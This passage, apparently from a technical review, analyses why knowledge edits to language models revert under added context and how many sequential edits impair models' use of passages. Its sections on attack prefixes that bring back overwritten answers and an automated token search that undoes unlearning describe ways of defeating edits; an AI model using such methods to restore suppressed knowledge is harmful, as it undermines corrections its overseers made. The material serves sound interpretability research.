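| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

Editing with the negated sentence had a similar effect. After CounterFact edits of the form "is not English", the model still completed the positive question with "English" 81.5% of the time.

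Because "not" comes after the subject, the edited layer still writes the full edit, and any adjustment for the negation must happen in the layers above. Gradient descent did little to encourage that adjustment, because it optimized the vector to produce "English" and never penalized "English" where it would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues conclude that edits work through shortcuts, much as a small change to an image can fool a classifier, and that all nine methods fail under negation. But on WikiCounterFact the models rarely gave the edited answer after "is not". Liu and colleagues also don't report how unedited models complete the same negated sentences. An unedited model might well write, correctly, that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, so the edit may not be responsible for every such answer.

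The true-or-false results have two possible causes. One is that the instruction comes before the subject and could shift the subject's key. The other is that the required answer is "True", a word the edit was not optimized to produce, like "linguist" in Niu and colleagues' Anaxagoras example.

### Edits that need their original context

An edit can also fail when the text that preceded a fact in training is missing from the prompt. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on whole passages that each contained several new facts, using ordinary fine-tuning and two variants that use fewer computing resources. They asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in the passage, the worse the models recalled it, and scores for word overlap with the correct answer fell by up to 56.0%. Putting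 the original preceding text back in front of the question almost restored the probability of the correct answer, even though that text didn't contain the answer.

Zhou and colleagues call this "context reliance". They prove that it can arise after one step of gradient descent in a simplified transformer that divides its attention between a relevant token and a context token. That step links the new answer to a mixture of the two tokens rather than to the relevant token alone.

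An invented example shows how this brings back an old answer. Suppose the relevant token alone gives the old answer 5 points. During training, the context token takes half the attention, so the old answer gets only 2.5 points, and an update that gives the new answer 3 points is enough for it to win. If the context token is then removed, the old answer gets its full 5 points. The new answer still gets 3, assuming the two tokens' vectors are unrelated and equally long, so the old answer wins again.

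Simple remedies helped little. Splitting the passages into separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but worsened recall of earlier ones, perhaps because pronouns lost their referents. Training on paraphrases made recall worse throughout. Zhou and colleagues' method, COIN, trains the model to make similar predictions from the whole preceding text and from only the last few tokens. It reduced the drop in word-overlap score between the first and last facts in a passage from 41.8% with fine-tuning to 22.9%.

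Zhou and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT for this kind of reliance. Both methods use short prompts with many different openings, which should make an edit depend less on any one of them. But Yang and colleagues showed that ROME edits can still rely on these openings. With the corrected code, most of their edits to single-token subjects worked only after an opening used during editing.

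## Why the original answer returns: three explanations compared

An edited model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" when the prompt appears alone, but with "Paris" when other text comes before it. Three plausible explanations place the failure in different parts of the model.

The original answer, "Paris", could return for three reasons. The first is weakening, in which text before "Tower" changes the key that the edited layer receives at that token, so the layer writes less of the edit and the score for "Rome" falls. The second is copying, in which the layer may write the whole edit, but attention heads copy "Paris" from the prompt and raise its score above that of "Rome". The third is recovery, in which heads retrieve "Paris" from weights that the edit didn't change, such as other MLP layers or the heads' own value and output matrices.

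All three effects can occur on the same prompt, and they are not fully distinct. For example, when key overlap falls, the edited layer also cancels less of its old output, so weakening can let some of the old association through that layer.

Recovery can also start from more than one token. In an example from Park and colleagues, an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. When "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" comes before "Tim Cook, who works for", the logit lens shows "Apple" emerging in the later layers, although the prompt doesn't contain the word. Attention heads might be reading what remains of the old fact at "Cook". They might also be reading "iPhone", because the edit didn't change the link between the iPhone and Apple. In that case the heads would attend to the context, as copying heads do, but the answer would come from the weights.

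### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the effect that each explanation predicts for three kinds of context, after an edit from Paris to Rome.

| | Context names Paris | Context names Madrid | Context has only a related word, such as "Seine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | Rome loses points | Rome loses points | Rome loses points |
| Copying | Paris gains points | Madrid gains points and Paris does not | No effect |
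| Recovery | Paris gets points from the weights | Paris gets points from the weights, so it can win without appearing in the prompt | Paris gets points from the weights |

A context that names Paris, the original answer, is the least useful for telling the three explanations apart, because all three predict that Paris will become more likely relative to Rome, the edited answer. A context that names Madrid distinguishes copying from the context from recovery of the original answer, as Yu and colleagues' false capitals did in unedited models. But most tests of edited models use contexts that name the original answer, and so does the most detailed study of why that answer returns.

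### Prompts built to bring the original answer back

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the edited answer to the plain question but returns to the original answer when a particular text comes first. They used three such texts, or attack prefixes:

- a summary of the original answer's Wikipedia page, at most three sentences long
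- the original answer repeated several times
- a question that contains the subject, the relation and the original answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

None of these has to contradict the edit. The question is about the old fact but doesn't state it, and the repeated answer doesn't state any fact.

Xie and colleagues tested seven editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how often Llama 3 returned to the original answer on prompts built from CounterFact. MEND trains a second network to propose weight changes. PMET and AlphaEdit are successors to MEMIT.

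| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| ROME, corrected code | 55% | 64% | 40% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Whether MEMIT or ROME edits revert more often depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT edits reverted less often than ROME edits after every kind of prefix (31% to 37%, against 53% to 64%). In Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT edits reverted more often after summaries (74% against 60%) and repeated answers (79% against 49%).

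These rates don't measure how common reversion is, because Xie and colleagues selected prompts on which it had occurred. They started with facts that the unedited model recalled correctly, edited each one with ROME, and kept the prompts on which the edited model gave the original answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results, which left 1,011 prompts from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE. So ROME's 55% is a share of prompts on which at least one of the three editors had already failed, and the share among all edits would be lower.

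The comparison between editors is still useful because PMET and AlphaEdit had the highest rates after summaries and repeated answers, even though neither had a part in the selection. A prompt that makes one editor fail therefore often makes others fail too, which suggests that some facts and prefixes are a problem for this whole family of methods.

### A weaker edit at the subject

Xie and colleagues used activation patching to look for the cause. They ran the edited model on the question alone and again with the prefix in front. They then repeated the run without the prefix, replacing the vector at one token and one layer with the corresponding vector from the prefixed run.

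Patching the last subject token in the earlier layers substantially lowered the edited answer's probability, but the original answer didn't overtake it. This drop is the best evidence for weakening. The plain question doesn't contain the original answer, so the drop can't come from the final token copying that answer from the prompt.

One alternative is that the subject's vector had absorbed "Paris" from the prefix and carried it into the plain run. To check this, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector $h^{\ell}$ at the last subject token in each layer. They defined an inhibition score for the edited answer:

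$$\text{IS}^{\ell}(o^*) = -\log P_{\text{lens}}(o^* \mid h^{\ell})$$

$P_{\text{lens}}$ is the probability that the logit lens assigns to a word. Each extra point in the score divides the edited answer's probability by about 2.7, making that answer harder to read from the vector. In Llama 3, the score was higher with the prefix than without it in roughly layers 5 to 15. Even with the prefix, the original answer ranked below the edited one throughout the early layers. The prefix therefore seems to have suppressed the edited answer at the subject without replacing it with the original answer.

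The inhibition score is an indirect measure of how much of the edit the layer writes. It is computed from the residual stream, which attention in other layers has also changed, and the score would rise if the prefix made unrelated words more likely. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, whose vectors are far from their final form. Computing key overlap for the same prompts would be a more direct test.

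Rephrased questions provide some evidence that changes in the key matter. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the subject's key in 500 original prompts with its key in rephrased versions, at each layer from 5 to 25. In higher layers, the similarity between the keys and the success rate of ROME edits on rephrased prompts fell together. The paper treats the change in keys as a partial cause. But an edit in a higher layer also leaves fewer layers in which attention heads can read it, so this pattern can't show how much of the failure comes from the keys.

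Patching the final token had a larger effect. In the later layers, it made the original answer more probable than the edited one, which Xie and colleagues call the "Reversal of the Residual Stream". But by those layers the final token's vector already contains most of the information attention brings to it, and after the last layer the vector completely determines the output. Patching it at that point must reproduce the prefixed run's answer, whichever explanation is correct. The result shows roughly where in the network the answer changes, but not why.

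### Late heads that write the original answer

Xie and colleagues then looked for the components that bring the original answer to the final token. The logit lens showed that MLPs lowered the answer's probability, while some late attention blocks raised it considerably. They set the output of selected late attention blocks to zero during the prefixed run and repeated the patching at the final token with the resulting vectors. The original answer no longer overtook the edited one.

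They next read each head's output through the logit lens. They removed every head whose output gave the original answer a probability above 0.1, and measured the average probability of each answer on prefixed prompts.

| Model and editor | Original answer, intact | Original answer, heads removed | Edited answer, intact | Edited answer, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
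| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.0% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 22.2% |

The heads help produce the original answer, since removing them lowered its probability by 16 to 25 percentage points. But this only partly restored the edited answer. In Llama 3 after ROME, the original answer lost 21.6 points and the edited answer gained 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other words. The original answer also remained more probable than the edited one on average in all six rows. Other heads may have supported the original answer too, later layers may have compensated for the removal, or the edit may have been too weak at the subject to prevail even with less competition.

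Xie and colleagues also took the heads apart with singular value decomposition. It writes a head's output as a sum of fixed directions:

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\, v_i^\top x$$

The directions $u_i$, the input patterns $v_i$ and the strengths $\sigma_i$ come from the head's output matrix. The vector $x$ is the mixture of information the head gathers from the tokens it attends to. The head can therefore write only in the directions its weights make available, and the prompt determines how much of each it writes.

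They ranked the directions by how much removing each one lowered the original answer's probability under the logit lens. In head 20 of layer 27 in Llama 3, edited with ROME, the top 5% of directions were enough to put the original answer among the five highest-scoring words in 64.4% of cases. The edited answer was among those five in 4.6% of cases. The ranking accounts for part of this difference because it selected directions that support the original answer.

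Removing the directions while the model ran is a better test. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, removing the top 10% of directions lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the edited answer's from 16.1% to 22.7%. The edited answer gained about half of what the original one lost, compared with a fifth when Xie and colleagues removed whole heads. Whole heads probably also carry information that helps the edited answer, and removing only a few directions spares more of it.

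### Copying could produce the same results

Xie and colleagues give the recovery explanation, concluding that late heads bring in original knowledge and that particular directions in the heads' output matrices encode it. But two of the three prefixes always contain the original answer, and a Wikipedia summary of Paris will nearly always contain the word "Paris". Heads that copy the answer from the prefix would produce the same results in every test above. They would write "Paris" at the final token, the logit lens would detect it, and removing the heads would lower the probability of "Paris".

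The singular vectors can't rule this out. A head needs an output direction that raises the score of "Paris" whether it attends to "Paris" in the prefix or to a remnant of the old fact at "Tower". The two cases differ in $x$, which depends on the token the head attends to, and decomposing the output matrix doesn't reveal $x$.

The heads' location in late layers doesn't help either, because ordinary copying also happens there. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave unedited Qwen3-8B short prompts that stated a name and asked for it back. They let the model read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its 36 layers, but it did with many windows in the second half. The layers around layer 20 and those near the end mattered most. The heads that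 Xie and colleagues examined in Llama 3 are in layers 23 to 31 of 32, where one would expect to find copying heads.

Late layers also help determine the answer when the prompt contains no answer to copy. *Where Knowledge Collides* trained models on invented biographies, including 1,000 about people with two conflicting universities or employers, and then asked for the fact in prompts that contained neither answer. Late attention again had the most influence. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, replacing the attention output at layer 14 with that of a model trained without the conflict changed the answer in 61.9% of the cases tested, and in 42.5% for conflicts about real facts. Late heads can therefore determine which of two stored answers the model gives, so an effect in late layers is consistent with recovery as well as copying.

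A head's usual role is not a reliable guide either, since the same head can favour the context in one kind of prompt and memory in another. What would settle the matter is which token each head reads when it writes "Paris". *Summing Up the Facts* has a method for this. A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so one can also split its effect on the score of "Paris" by token:

$$D(o) = \sum_j A_{ij}\; w_o \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j$$

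As before, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from the final token $i$ to token $j$, and $w_o$ is the part of the output matrix that scores the original answer. The formula ignores the final rescaling of the residual stream. The head would be copying if most of the sum came from "Paris" in the prefix, or recovering the old fact if most came from "Tower". A large share from "Seine" would mean the head had retrieved Paris from a related word.

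*Summing Up the Facts* warns that the split can mislead in longer prompts, because models move information between tokens. A head that attends to "Tower" may pick up information that the model had already moved there from the prefix. In Xie and colleagues' prompts, the original answer ranks low in the early layers, which makes such a transfer less likely, but it could still happen in later layers.

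### When the prompt doesn't contain the original answer

Copying can't explain why the original answer returns when it is nowhere in the prompt. On CHED, more of MEMIT's edits failed when the prompt contained a word only related to the original answer, so something besides copying must weaken edits. Failures rose much more when the prompt named the original answer itself, which suggests that copying adds substantially to the effect.

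It is uncertain how much more harm a context does when it names the original answer. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another editor in the same family, also reports results on CHED. MEMIT's success rate was 73.6% when the context named the original answer and 70.4% when it contained only a related word. AlphaEdit's rates were 88.6% and 87.9%. In these results, naming the answer did no extra harm. The scoring may explain some of the disagreement with Park and colleagues, whose strict rule penalizes any mention of the original answer. A model that has just read "basketball" may well use the word again after correctly answering "soccer".

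Success rates also don't show how often the original answer itself returned. Ma and colleagues measured this separately and found that about a quarter of ROME's edits reverted after a passage about the subject that didn't contain the original answer. The passage must have brought that answer back without supplying it. Weakening and recovery together could explain these reversals. Weakening alone could explain them only if enough of the old association came through the edited layer itself.

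Ma and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their result is more relevant here than the original answers Holmov and colleagues recovered with a shared mask.

Xie and colleagues offer further evidence from unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to stop answering questions about each of 50 targets, using gradient ascent to make the unwanted text less likely. They then used an automated search to find a string of tokens that made the model answer a question again when added after it. Filtering for cases where this worked left 50 prompts covering 26 targets.

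Late heads were again active when the forgotten answer returned. Removing the top 5% of directions in these heads lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29.0%. The added string comes after the question, so it can't have changed the vector at a name inside the question, which leaves recovery and copying as explanations. Recovery is more plausible here than in the editing experiments because the string was meant to trigger the answer, not state it. But the search could choose any tokens, including pieces of the answer, so some copying remains possible.

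The parallel with editing is also loose. Gradient ascent on a whole model is very different from a single change to one MLP matrix, and when a model refuses to answer, the original answer has no strong rival. The unlearning results show that late heads can help restore an answer that training had suppressed, but not that this happened after ROME and MEMIT edits.

### An invented sum

A small calculation shows how the three explanations can combine. All the numbers are invented, and a single attention head stands in for all the heads that read the subject or the context:

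$$\text{edited score} = 10 \times \text{key overlap} \times \text{attention to the subject}$$

$$\text{context score} = 8 \times \text{attention to the context answer}$$

Without context, the overlap is 1 and the head gives the subject 0.8 of its attention, so Rome scores 8. When the context includes a sentence that names another city, the head gives the subject 0.4 of its attention and that city 0.5. Even if the edited layer still writes the full edit, Rome's score drops to 4 because the subject gets half as much attention, and the city in the context also scores 4.

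Weakening breaks the tie because, if the sentence also lowers key overlap to 0.72, Rome scores 2.88 and the city in the context scores 4.

A remnant of the original fact can break the tie too, but only in favour of Paris. Suppose that weights outside the edited layer always add 1 point to Paris:

| Context | Key overlap | Rome | Paris | Madrid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Rome |
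| Names Paris | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Paris |
| Names Madrid | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Tie |
| Names Paris | 0.72 | 2.88 | 5 | 0 | Paris |
| Names Madrid | 0.72 | 2.88 | 1 | 4 | Madrid |

In the second row, copying supplies 4 of Paris's 5 points and the remnant supplies only 1, but that 1 point decides the outcome. An experimenter who removed the remnant and saw the model stop answering "Paris" might be misled into concluding that recovery was the main cause.

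The sum also shows why removing heads might only partly restore an edit. In the fourth row, removing all the copying would leave Paris with 1 point, and Rome would win. Removing half of it would leave Paris with 3 points, still just ahead of Rome's 2.88. If the heads that Xie and colleagues removed did only part of the copying, removing them should have a similar result.

Explaining why a related word brings back the original answer requires an extra assumption. Suppose that "Seine" takes the same 0.5 of the head's attention and lowers the overlap to 0.72. Rome still beats Paris by 2.88 to 1, because the context doesn't contain "Paris" for the head to copy. Paris wins only if attending to "Seine" also raises the score for Paris. At 4 points per unit of attention, "Seine" would add 2 points, and Paris would lead by 3 to 2.88. If the overlap stayed at 1, Rome would keep its 4 points and win.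 In this version, the edit fails only when the related word both weakens the edit and helps the head recall Paris.

### An experiment that would separate them

A fair test would begin with facts that the model knows. The experimenter would edit each fact with ROME and keep every edit that works on the plain question, including those that no context defeats. The experimenter would then put a short sentence before the question, such as "The postcard showed" followed by "Paris", "Madrid", "the Seine" or "a bicycle". None of these sentences gives the tower's location, so any answer but Rome is a failure. Madrid should be about as common in ordinary text as Paris, the original answer, because Yu and colleagues found that the frequency of a city's name affects how often a model copies it.

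The experimenter would first compute key overlap at "Tower" for each prompt, which requires only the keys and the matrix $C$ from the edit. If edits fail about as often at high overlap as at low overlap, weakening can't be the main cause.

Weakening and copying could each be tested directly with an intervention. For weakening, the experimenter would replace the edited layer's MLP output at "Tower" with its output from the plain question. Any return of "Rome" would be due to restoring the missing part of the edit.

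The experimenter would block copying with what He and colleagues call attention lobotomy, which sets a single attention weight to zero after the softmax and so leaves the other weights unchanged. In the invented sum, this would remove the context's score but leave attention to the subject at 0.4. This would separate the effect of the copied answer from the effect of divided attention.

Blocking only the link from the final token to "Paris" might not be enough, since another token could pass information about "Paris" to the final token. In He and colleagues' tests, when they blocked the final token from reading a name, the model almost never recovered it from the rest of the prompt. But it did so more often when a fitting description such as "a physicist" came after "Einstein". The experimenter should therefore also block the question's other tokens from reading "Paris". For "Tower", the block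 should start above the edited layer, because below it, attention from "Tower" to "Paris" is one of the ways in which context changes the key.

The two interventions should be run separately as well as together. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) made unedited models answer from the context instead of from memory by strengthening attention to the answer in the context and replacing the outputs of important recall MLPs with their averages. Because it made both changes at once, we can't tell whether either would have been enough on its own.

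If the model still answers "Paris" after both interventions, recovery is the most likely cause, and splitting the late heads' output by token would show whether the recovery starts at "Tower" or at a related word. Invented landmarks would provide a further check, because a ROME edit that places a nonexistent tower in Rome has no original fact to compete with. The experimenter would match these edits to the Eiffel Tower edits by the probability of "Rome" on the plain question. If a sentence naming Paris overrides both kinds of edit equally often, the remnants of the original fact add little. If it overrides the Eiffel Tower edits more often, the difference estimates how much recovery contributes.

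A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to move the name of a city from before the subject to after it. Text after the subject can't change the subject's key, so in "The Eiffel Tower, shown on a postcard of Paris, is in", the model can copy "Paris", but the context can't weaken the edit at the edited layer. Comparing the two positions would show how much of the context's effect depends on changing how the model processes "Tower". Liu and colleagues' negated questions also put the new text after the subject, but "not" doesn't give the model another answer to copy.

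## How many edits change the use of context on unedited facts

A thousand edits to a model, none of them about the Colosseum, could still change how the model uses context about it. If a user gives the model a passage that places the Colosseum in Milan and asks where the Colosseum is, the edited model may be more or less likely than the original to answer "Milan".

Park and colleagues used CHED to test a different question, whether an edited fact survives a contradicting context. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* also concerns edited facts. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the edited answer 79.4% of the time on a multiple-choice test, but only 5.9% of the time after a passage that supported the original answer. The unedited model chose the edited answer 14.0% of the time after such a passage. These results don't show how an edited model uses passages about unedited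 facts.

Many edits together may change how the model uses context on unedited facts. Different subjects' keys usually overlap slightly, so each edit also slightly changes the MLP output at other subjects. If 1,000 equally large edits each add 1% of their change at "Colosseum", in unrelated directions, the combined change is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$, or a third of a full edit. The same could happen at every token of the passage.

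In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Atul Anand (September 2026) tested whether many edits change how a model uses context on unedited facts. Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked about subjects that appeared in none of them. Anand used only the 174 of 500 candidate questions that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three prompt wordings. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices. Anand chose the gentler LoRA setting for how well it made the edits and preserved neighbouring facts, not for its effect on context use.

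### Scoring the choice between memory and a passage

For each question $q$ and passage $c$, Anand compared the probabilities of two fixed answers:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

Here $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model gives without a passage, such as Rome, and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing answer, such as Milan. If the model gives Rome a probability of 0.6 and Milan 0.2, $M$ is about −1.1. Anand then reversed the sign for passages that state $y_{\text{mem}}$, so that a positive score always means the model gives the passage's answer a higher probability than the other answer.

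Each question came with four kinds of passage:

- one that agrees with the remembered answer
- one that presents the alternative as a genuine update
- one that states the alternative as a plain, false claim
- one that backs the alternative with unsupported authority

The agreeing passage and the plain false claim differ only in the answer, which helps to separate a tendency to follow passages from a preference for a particular word. Pooling the four conditions would hide important changes, because a model that became more willing to follow any passage would do better on genuine updates and worse on false claims.

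### Why the average hides the change

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with a false passage. Before editing, it scores +10 on one, strongly favouring the passage, and −10 on the other, strongly favouring memory. After editing, it scores +4 and −4. The average is still zero, but the standard deviation has fallen from 10 to 4 because the model's preference is now much weaker in both cases.

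Anand's pilot had a similar result with the more aggressive LoRA setting. The average score on false claims fell by 2.70 and the median change was −6.06, while the standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56. The model followed the passage on more questions than before editing, although its typical score had moved towards memory. Anand therefore reports the spread, which is the standard deviation after editing divided by that before.

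A smaller spread isn't necessarily harmful. If every score halved, the model would make the same choices and rank them in the same order of confidence. The second measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, depends only on that order and on which choices are wrong. The curve describes a system that answers only when the score is far enough from zero. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A larger area means confidence is a worse guide to which answers are right.

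Suppose a system answers four questions, most confident first, and gets one wrong. If the error is its least confident answer, the risk after one, two, three and four answers is 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which averages 0.06. If the error is its most confident answer, the risk is 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which averages 0.52. Accuracy over all four questions is 75% in both cases.

### What a thousand edits did to Qwen

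The table gives the spread for plain false claims. Perplexity and MMLU, the broad knowledge test, track general damage.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
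| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

MEMIT reduced the spread to 0.62 of its former value and lowered the MMLU score by about two points. Gentle LoRA reduced the spread almost as much with no change in the MMLU score, but perplexity tripled. Every MMLU score in the study is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests that the test had 400 questions. The unchanged score means that the model answered the same number of questions correctly, though not necessarily the same ones.

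After gentle LoRA, the error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, roughly three times the rise in overall error. A system that abstained when unsure would therefore lose much of the benefit of abstaining.

Gentle LoRA shifted the median score by 8.47 towards memory and MEMIT shifted it by 1.69 towards the passage, but the risk-coverage area rose by about 0.10 with both. So their common effect isn't an overall increase or decrease in reliance on context.

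AlphaEdit's result is not comparable, because 27.5% is close to guessing on a test with four options. Anand found that three of the five model-editor pairings fell to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100%. Other work also places the limit of these methods near a thousand edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) reports drastic failures after 1,000 edits under realistic evaluation. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), MEMIT on Llama-3-8B deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits and had almost entirely collapsed by 2,000. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu et al., 2025), most of the six editors tested broke down well before 3,000 edits.

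### Is it only general damage?

To test whether general damage to the model could explain why it weighs passages badly, Anand added random noise to the edited layers. Noise of the same size as the edits barely changed either measure. At the highest of five severities, noise cut MMLU to 37.25% but raised the risk-coverage area by only 0.088. MEMIT raised the area more, even though MMLU was still at 60.5%.

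Anand also compared MEMIT with noise that left MMLU slightly lower, at 56.5%. This noise shifted the median score towards the passage by 1.25, most of the shift that MEMIT produced. But the spread was lower after MEMIT than after the noise, by 0.37 on plain false claims (95% interval 0.28 to 0.45) and by about 0.25 on genuine updates and claims of authority. General damage could explain much of the move towards context, but not the loss of spread.

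Matching noise to an edit by size alone is a weak test because the direction of a change also matters. Zhang and colleagues added equally large random changes to different groups of singular directions in Llama 3's MLP matrices. Changing the strongest directions sharply reduced scores on a set of language tasks, but changing the weakest had little effect. Anand's severity sweep partly avoids this problem by comparing models at similar levels of damage. Noise confined to the directions that MEMIT's edits use would be a closer match.

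In another control, Anand trained each edit towards a different fact's answer. After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, these scrambled edits reduced the spread about as much as the real ones (0.45 and 0.49), so Anand treats that setting's result as a side effect of fine-tuning. The gentle LoRA result could also be a side effect, because none of the 57 Qwen checkpoints listed in the study combines scrambled answers with gentle LoRA. For MEMIT, 1,000 scrambled edits damaged the model too badly for the comparison to be useful.

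The gentle LoRA result recurred under other conditions. The risk-coverage area rose by 0.135 with paraphrased questions and by 0.074 on zsRE, though only 66 zsRE questions passed the filter. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 167 questions, it rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149 in three runs that differed only in the order of the edits. Each rise was more than ten times the largest rise from noise, but the size of the effect on Mistral remains uncertain.

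MEMIT reduced Mistral's MMLU accuracy to chance, so the evidence that MEMIT itself changes how a model uses context on unedited facts comes only from Qwen. In Qwen, applying the edits in two different orders gave nearly the same spread, 0.622 and 0.628.

### Answering from retrieved documents

Choosing between two fixed answers is an artificial task, so Anand also had the models answer freely from retrieved documents. The collection held a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question, plus 600 unrelated documents. The retriever fetched three documents per question, and every model received the same three. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after gentle LoRA.

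The retriever found all three competing documents every time. Few real document collections contain this much conflict, so the drop probably overstates the loss in ordinary use. Anand reports no retrieval accuracy for the models damaged by noise, so some of MEMIT's 14-point drop may come from general damage to the model.

Among five checkpoints from two editors, those with a larger rise in the area under the risk-coverage curve had lower retrieval accuracy. Predicting which individual facts would fail was harder. For gentle LoRA, the score after editing separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For MEMIT, the AUC was 0.51, lower than the 0.60 obtained from the model's confidence before editing.

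### Other evidence on context use

Anand's appears to be the only direct test of this question so far. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that making many edits with ROME or MEMIT lowers a model's scores on summarization, natural language inference, question answering and sentiment analysis. Summarization depends on text in the prompt, so the lower summarization scores are consistent with Anand's result. But none of these tasks is designed to make the prompt contradict a stored fact, and a general decline in the model's abilities could also lower the scores.

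Editing can also make a model underconfident, as Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*. Anand describes this as a finding about edited facts. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that edits consistently increase uncertainty in ways that standard success and locality scores miss. If editing also lowered confidence on unedited facts, that could shrink the spread. But if it shrank all scores in proportion, their order would stay the same, so it couldn't explain the larger risk-coverage area.

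Research on fine-tuning is a closer parallel to the LoRA results. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models at successive stages of instruction tuning, using passages that contradicted what the models had learned. Llama-2 7B's reliance on the passage rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its average score on standard tests, including reading comprehension, kept improving. The researchers attribute the fall to training examples that the model could answer without the context. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that models used context less after instruction tuning.

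The text that accompanies training questions also affects how a model uses context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained Qwen3 models with LoRA on questions that each came with eight documents, and varied how many were from the question's own field. Models trained with more documents from that field were better at using helpful context later, but also easier to mislead and less accurate without context. CounterFact edits come with no documents, so one would expect LoRA training on them to make a model rely more on memory. Gentle LoRA did shift Qwen in that direction. MEMIT's small shift was towards the passage, so this explanation doesn't apply to MEMIT.

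### No single layer is responsible

MEMIT changed five MLP matrices in Qwen. Anand saved the change to each one and applied them to the unedited model in different combinations. Applying any one change alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03. Applying all but one gave spreads between 0.79 and 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the full update. Leaving out any single layer therefore recovered about half of the loss, whereas it would recover a fifth on average if the five effects added up. The effects may compound from layer to layer, or the changes may do little until their combined size crosses a threshold.

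Large outputs from the edited layers are one possible cause. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the edited layers accounted for 85% of the summed lengths of all attention and MLP outputs. Layer 8's share rose from 1% to almost 40%. Outputs this large could obscure whatever distinguishes a relevant passage from an irrelevant one. But Gupta and colleagues made ten times as many edits as Anand, and in Qwen no layer's change had much effect by itself.

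After MEMIT, the copying heads might attend less selectively to the passage's answer, or they might attend as before but extract a weaker signal from it. The model might also recall the stored answer less reliably. Anand did not examine individual heads. The attention drift that Wang, Tang and colleagues measured doesn't show which explanation is right, because the harm they found arose when the prompt named an edited subject, and Anand's questions were about other subjects. Comparing each head's attention weights and direct effects on the same 174 questions before and after editing would help distinguish these explanations.
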